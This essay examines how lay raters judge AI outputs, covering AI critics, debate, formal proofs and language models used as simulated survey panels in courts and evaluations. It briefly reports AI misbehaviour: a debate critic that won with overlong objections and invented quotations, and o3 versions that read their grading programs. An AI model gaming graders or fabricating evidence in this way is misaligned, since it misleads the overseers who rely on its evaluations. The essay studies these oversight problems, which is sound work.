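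The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. The committee hopes this openness will encourage people to submit finished work. Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but STOC's *Call for Papers* holds reviewers responsible for their decisions. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk about the paper's ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

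A good talk is evidence that the author understands the paper, which makes some mistakes less likely, but someone can give a clear talk about a false theorem. Someone could also submit a correct proof by an AI and give a poor talk about it. A conference could reasonably reject that paper, because people come to learn from speakers and ask them questions. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure how many AI-written proofs are correct.

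### Advice from an AI

One remedy is to give raters an AI assistant that points out faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. The paper's own experiments used weaker models as judges of code and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, lowering the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on the judge's overall performance in the other two.

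The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its criticisms. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition is important for lay raters. A lay rater can test a criticism such as "try a list of 1,001 names", and then he no longer needs to trust the critic. The criticism "this dose is dangerous for someone with kidney disease" may be right, but he can only decide whether to believe it. If he does, the evaluator has collected the critic's judgement rather than his.

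Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured how far people follow such advice. Their 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, decided whether claims about the disease were true. In one condition, an AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time, and replied to the judge's questions. The judges' accuracy was 61.4% before the conversation and 60.0% after. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard the adviser argue for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end.

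The published figures imply that judges ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. Real assistants are right more than half the time, so their advice should usually help. At the same two rates, judges with an adviser that was right 90% of the time would be right about 79% of the time. That is much better than the 61% they managed alone, but worse than the 90% they would get by accepting everything the adviser said, so a panel like this would be no use for checking the adviser.

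### Debate between two AIs

Another remedy is to have two models argue for opposite answers, so that each might expose the other's mistakes. When Rahman and colleagues did this, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both mainstream and sceptical judges gained about seven points. Carro and colleagues got a similar result with less familiar topics in science and technology. In their main comparison, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser.

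The starting figure of 41.3% was low partly because the researchers chose about half the participants because they held a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of these people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Group verdicts that combined individual votes, weighted by confidence, were more accurate, rising from 45.8% correct before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement, which is a reason to collect verdicts separately.

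In both studies, one side argued for an answer known to be right and the other for an answer known to be wrong. People may do worse when both debaters are wrong or when the decisive evidence is too technical to explain in a few hundred words.

Debate can also keep a model's accuracy from falling during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured length, and without a limit the critic learned to win with long objections. With a weakened judge, it also invented quotations. A lay panel that follows an argument without checking it could be misled in the same ways.

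### Smaller parts, outcomes and formal proofs

If a whole answer is too hard to judge, an evaluator can divide the task into smaller checks. A lay rater may not be able to assess a ten-page report on a drug, but he can check whether a quotation appears in the cited source, and another rater can redo the arithmetic. This works when the checks reveal a difference that raters could not see in the whole answer. It fails if the only mistake is one that nobody thought to check for, such as a missing warning, so someone who knows the subject may have to write the list of checks.

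There is little measured evidence on whether dividing the work helps. Kenton and colleagues had the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower than with the ordinary format and then fell quickly. But the same judge still assessed the whole solution, so this tested layout more than dividing the work. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models settled their disagreements one step at a time instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest AI judge by 6.3% on average but slightly reduced that of the two stronger ones.

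When anyone can check an answer's result, the evaluator can score that result instead of raters' approval. In the mathematics experiment, training against known final answers gave the highest peak accuracy, 77.3%. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on correctness became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often than models trained on approval.

Outcome checks also miss some errors. A test that only uses lists of up to a thousand names will pass the faulty sorting program, and a final answer can be right even if the reasoning is wrong. Models can also target the test itself. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs on some evaluations.

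A formal proof is a stricter check. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it, so it works equally well for an AI's proof that no person has read. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Lean, for instance, defines division by zero as zero, so there is a valid proof that 1 divided by some number equals 0. A mathematician would understand why, but a lay reader might conclude that the computer had confirmed something absurd.

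### Whether an aided rater is still an ordinary person

On a question of fact, it doesn't matter if help makes raters less representative of the public. The sorting program loses names no matter who rates it, so an evaluator should use whatever help makes the verdict more accurate.

When the question is how people perceive something, the same help can ruin the measurement. Suppose a rater reads an advertisement for a health chatbot "built with doctors", and an AI critic points out that no doctor checks the individual answers. The rater is no longer misled, but people who see the advertisement without the critic still are. Lee and Moshirnia's worry about the "litigation audience" in copyright trials applies to this rater too. The evaluator should record what raters believe before they get any help. An aided rater would represent the audience only if its members normally read such advertisements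 with an AI assistant that gives similar warnings.

Questions about norms are harder to classify. A juror who has heard both sides knows more than a passer-by, yet the law still treats the jury as speaking for the community. Similarly, a panel that has read a fair debate about a chatbot's conduct could reasonably claim to give ordinary people's considered view, though not their first reaction. The claim would be weaker if the debaters were much more skilled than anyone on the panel, because the verdict might then depend on which side argued better. Kenton and colleagues warn that AI judges may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive talk on questions of value than in mathematics, and nothing suggests that lay people avoid this difficulty.

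Checking outcomes can supply facts relevant to a question about norms, but it can't answer the question. Suppose a cancer patient asks a chatbot about side effects, and the chatbot also volunteers that one in five people with her condition survive for five years. Medical records can show whether the figure is right, and a survey can show how many patients were glad to know and how many were distressed. Neither can determine how much distress would make it wrong to volunteer the figure. Similarly, records could supply the probability and size of a harm for the Hand formula, but they couldn't show that the formula is the right test of reasonable care.

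This also makes it hard to test whether any of the remedies improves judgments about norms. Both debate experiments measured success by counting how many people reached an answer the researchers already knew was correct, and nobody has such an answer for the cancer patient. An evaluator could still swap the order of the arguments, or have a different model argue each side, and see whether the panel's verdict changes. If it does, the panel is probably responding to the presentation. A verdict that stays the same is more reliable, but it could still be wrong.

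## Language models in place of the lay panel

In a simulated panel, a language model supplies the answers that an evaluator would otherwise collect from people. Social scientists call this silicon sampling. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes an early study that gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of American voters and got a spread of opinions like that in a national election survey. The main attraction is the low cost. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, cites an estimate that one survey costs the US government $65,000, whereas a model can answer the same questions thousands of times for very little.

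### Judges who asked a chatbot

Some American judges have tried a much simpler version. US courts often give a disputed word its "ordinary meaning", the way ordinary speakers of English would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the parties disputed whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether that was landscaping and got a yes from both. The court decided the case without settling what the word meant, but Newsom wrote separately to suggest that chatbots might help judges, because they are trained on an enormous range of everyday writing.

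Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording of the answers varied, but they consistently required some tangible force. (The robber in the case had only pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court still applied a longer sentence for physically restraining someone.)

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a court in Washington, DC overturned a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a hot car. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that everybody knows this is dangerous. He had put the question to ChatGPT, and its answer was that leaving a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F was harmful, but that leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F might or might not be harmful. According to Lawfare, the majority opinion rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, while a third judge was open to courts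 using such tools.

Deahl asked about facts, and a chatbot knows many facts that most people don't. He conceded that a chatbot was not a good proxy for common knowledge, but thought that a fact missing from its answers was unlikely to be common knowledge.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, make two objections to the judges' method. It may be unreliable, like a survey of one person by an interviewer who improvises the questions. It may also measure the wrong thing, since nobody has shown that a chatbot's answers match the linguistic judgments of the people whose language is in dispute. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* provides some evidence for the first objection. It reports answers that chatbots gave to the judges' questions in April 2025. ChatGPT-4o now began its trampoline answer by saying that it depended on the context,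 and Claude answered yes to both questions about dogs.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections by putting 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine wordings. About 30 lay people had already judged each dispute. One wording replaced "yes or no" with "no or yes", and another asked whether the customer was *not* covered. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of dispute and model. A lawyer could therefore keep rewording the question until a chatbot gave the answer the client wanted.

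The figure of 9 in 2,070 understates how well the best models did. Many of the models were small, and some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. With the plainest wording, its answers predicted the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered", but the researchers had used the human verdicts to set the cut-off.

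In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint and the tub cracked. Her insurance covered escapes of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured saying it did.

Newer models may well cope better with rewording, but a consistent answer can still misrepresent what people think or hide disagreement among them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that a chatbot may answer the trampoline question with an unqualified yes to one prompt and an unqualified no to another. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested polling 100 ordinary speakers of English about such questions. A poll would at least show the judge whether the speakers split 95 to 5 or 55 to 45.

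### Arbel's simulated experiments

Arbel uses a more careful method. A model that sees two versions of a case side by side may treat them differently only because the comparison implies that it should. Arbel therefore gives each session only one version, chosen at random. A model accessed through a programming interface keeps no memory between sessions, so he can treat each session as a separate participant in an experiment. Comparing the average answers to the two versions shows which way a change in the facts moves the answers, even if a model's 6 out of 10 doesn't mean the same as a person's.

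He repeated three published studies of lay judgment with up to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected about 10,000 simulated judgments. He ran each study with and without personas, which are descriptions of a person for the model to play, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat.

The first study was Jaeger's experiment on negligence, in which common practice affected people's verdicts more than the costs and benefits of a precaution did. The second, by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, was about a customer who buys something mainly to earn reward points. The shop assistant lies about either what the product is or whether it earns points. People said the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also said he had consented more fully when the lie was about points.

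The table shows how much each change raised the average rating. The models' figures are from the runs with personas.

| Change in the facts | Rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others take the precaution, rather than few | Negligence (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, rather than not | Negligence (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| The lie is about points, rather than the product | How much it mattered (1 to 7) | 0.85 | 1.40 |
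| The lie is about points, rather than the product | How far he consented (1 to 7) | 1.04 | 0.35 |

Every change moved the models' ratings in the same direction as people's, but by different amounts. The effect of cost was four times as large as in people's ratings, and the effect on consent was a third as large. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters.

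Even the ranking of custom above cost is weaker in the models. Custom had 4.5 times as large an effect as cost among Jaeger's participants, but only 2.2 times as large an effect in the models. Without personas, the models' effects were closer still, at 8.50 for custom and 6.75 for cost. The models may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to matter. They may also reflect a real tendency that Jaeger's sample of 99 was too small to reveal, since cost did have some effect in his later, larger experiments.

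In the third study, a customer had been promised that there were no fees, but the fine print allowed a charge of $2.99 on every payment. Lay participants thought a court would probably enforce the charge, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models put the three ratings in the same order, but this can't show that they answered like lay people, because legally trained participants had also given that order. The scores of five of the eight models were closer to those of the lay participants than to those of the legally trained ones, which could easily be chance.

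Separate sessions also don't stop a model from drawing on its training data. A model trained on text about Jaeger's experiment could apply the finding, that people care about custom, whenever a session mentions that 90% of others take a precaution. Arbel acknowledges that he can't rule out all such leakage.

Thousands of sessions with a model are also not equivalent to thousands of people. The negligence study collected 5,544 answers from seven models, so its tiny margins of error show how precisely Arbel measured those models, not how closely they resemble the public. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that repeated answers from a model are not a random sample of anyone's opinions. Asking a model once how a population would divide, instead of asking it many times to answer as a member of that population, cut the gap from the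 human results by more than half.

### The Duke study

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco of Duke University compared the quantities that people and models consider reasonable. They used 25 questions, 13 of them from Tobia's study of average, ideal and reasonable amounts. About half of the 500 American participants gave the quantities they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the ones they considered ideal. The researchers also asked 26 models for the reasonable quantities, 20 times each.

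| Reasonable quantity | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can bar a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

The spread of the answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, and the overall distribution differed on 23. On 19 questions, one group tended to give higher answers than the other. The models usually agreed with one another much more than people did. For example, the models almost always answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering.

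Patel and colleagues conclude that the models did fairly well for such a vague standard and that their typical answers were never wildly different from people's. The second conclusion is hard to accept for immigrant detention, where the models' median was nine times as long as people's. Patel and colleagues also suggest that the models lean towards government and corporations.

The answers in the table fit that reading, but some could simply be legal rules that a model recalled. US immigration law allows a standard period of 90 days for removing someone after a final order, and some states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A model that recalls a rule is answering a different question from a person who has to work out what seems reasonable.

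The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated participants. The largest gap was in education, with an average similarity of 0.706 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for people without one. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. Their significance tests used thousands of artificial pairings drawn from the same few hundred people, so the low p-values are weak evidence that a new sample would show the same pattern.

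### Agreement with an average

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used a model to score whether chatbots support their users' control over their own lives. A chatbot might do this by asking what an unclear request means or by leaving a major decision to the user. The judge, OpenAI's o3, started each reply at 10 points and deducted points for listed faults. To check o3's scores, the researchers had 468 crowd workers assess 900 of the replies, with about five workers per reply. o3 agreed with the workers' average score more closely than a single worker agreed with the average of the others (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583 versus 0.320).

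A model's score can be closer to the panel's average than most workers' scores are, but this doesn't show that the model understands people better than they understand each other. Averaging removes most of the individual variation that remains in each worker's score. Suppose five workers give a reply 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Their average is 6, so a model that scores the reply 5 misses it by one point. The workers who gave 2 and 10 each miss the average of the other four by 5 points, and those who gave 4 and 8 each miss by 2.5. The model has a smaller error than four of the five workers, although its score matches none of theirs.

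A fairer comparison is between o3 and a panel. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the two published alphas imply that o3 tracked the workers' shared judgment about as well as the average rating of roughly five workers, though the estimate is imprecise because alpha isn't a simple correlation. That would still be a good result for a cheap judge. But the workers had materials as similar as possible to o3's, so the study mainly shows that o3 can apply a set of criteria, not that it can predict what the public thinks about human agency. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the crowd as the source of right answers, and when they inspected disagreements, they tended to agree with o3.

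### Lost minorities and circular tests

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and found that its estimates of population averages were moderately accurate but that it understated how much opinions vary. An evaluator applying a standard such as the Federal Trade Commission's "significant minority" needs to measure that variation.

The evidence that personas solve this problem is poor. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that richer personas fail to make models answer like particular individuals. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment in which different models gave significantly different answers when given the same descriptions. Arbel cites another experiment in which models sometimes sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. If an evaluator asked a model to answer as the Black raters who judged the chatbot's reply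 about lynching, the model might therefore give the answers other people imagine Black raters would give.

Using a simulated panel to evaluate an AI is also partly circular. Suppose a developer uses its own model to simulate 1,000 users and judge whether the company's chatbot flatters them. If training has made the model rate flattery as helpful, the simulated users will approve of it for the same reason the chatbot produces it. Using another company's model helps only partly. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

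Simulated panels are especially unsuitable for testing whether people can recognise AI output. Some models now spot generated portraits better than young adults do, so a simulated panel might catch a forgery that would fool nearly everyone. Instructing the models to role-play ordinary people does not guarantee that they would miss the forgeries people miss.

### Pilot studies and checks on intuition

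Simulated panels can still be useful even if most of these objections are right. The safest use is to improve a study before people answer it, which is the aim of *UnexpectedParrots*. If simulated raters take "harmful to any other people" to mean the most sensitive person imaginable, the evaluator can fix the wording before paying anyone. A regulator could also use a simulation to decide whether a survey is worth commissioning. Arbel's example is the Federal Trade Commission's review of "Made in USA" claims, which relied on a consumer survey that was 25 years old.

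*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) suggests that even biased answers from a model can improve an estimate from a small human sample. Suppose an advertisement misleads a share *p* of its readers, and earlier comparisons show that the model's estimates of such shares typically miss by *b*, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In the best weighted average of the two estimates, the model counts for as much as

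*p*(1 − *p*) / *b*²

extra people. If *p* is 30% and *b* is 8 percentage points, that is 0.21 / 0.0064, or about 33 people. This would be a real help to a survey of 100 and almost none to a survey of 1,000. Running the model another million times would not raise the figure, because repetition doesn't remove bias.

Arbel also proposes simulated panels as a check on judges. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), Judge Kimba Wood ruled that no reasonable person would have taken a television commercial as a serious offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Arbel suggests that a judge in her position could, before ruling, see how simulated teenagers understand the commercial. The judge would disclose the model and the prompts so that both sides could challenge them, and could still disagree with the result.

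If many simulated teenagers take the offer seriously, the judge has a good reason to ask for evidence about real ones. The judge learns little if none do, because a simulated panel is likely to miss a sizeable minority, and a ruling that no reasonable person could disagree depends on whether such a minority exists.

### Validating a simulated panel

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes relying on a model's estimates only after researchers have calibrated them on human data and the results have passed an equivalence test. The rule excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation.

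The researcher first writes new questions of the kind she wants the model to answer, since published ones may be in the model's training data. She fixes the model version, the prompts and the personas, and then puts the questions to people from the target population. She uses some of the questions to correct the model's typical errors and the rest to test it.

In the test, she compares whole distributions as well as averages. For the chatbot reply that 75 people scored 0 for harm and 25 scored 4, a simulated panel that gave 100 scores of 1 would match the human average but none of the human scores. A simple measure of the gap is the share of scores that would have to change to make the two distributions identical, which is 100% here. Two random halves of the human panel will also differ a little, so she should calculate the same figure for them as a baseline.

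She then repeats the comparison for each subgroup that matters to the standard, recruiting extra people from small groups. She should also reword the questions and check that the model's verdicts stay the same. She sets the margin for the equivalence test before seeing any results, and accepts the model only if it passes.

A pass applies only to similar questions and to the version of the model that was tested. In Arbel's experiments, Mistral Medium came closest to people's answers on negligence, while Grok-4-Fast came closest on consent. Public attitudes also change after a model's training ends, so the evaluator needs to collect new human answers from time to time.

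Using a language model in place of a lay panel makes sense for a company with thousands of similar advertisements to screen. An evaluator with a single question would have to ask people that question to validate the model, and would then already have the answer.
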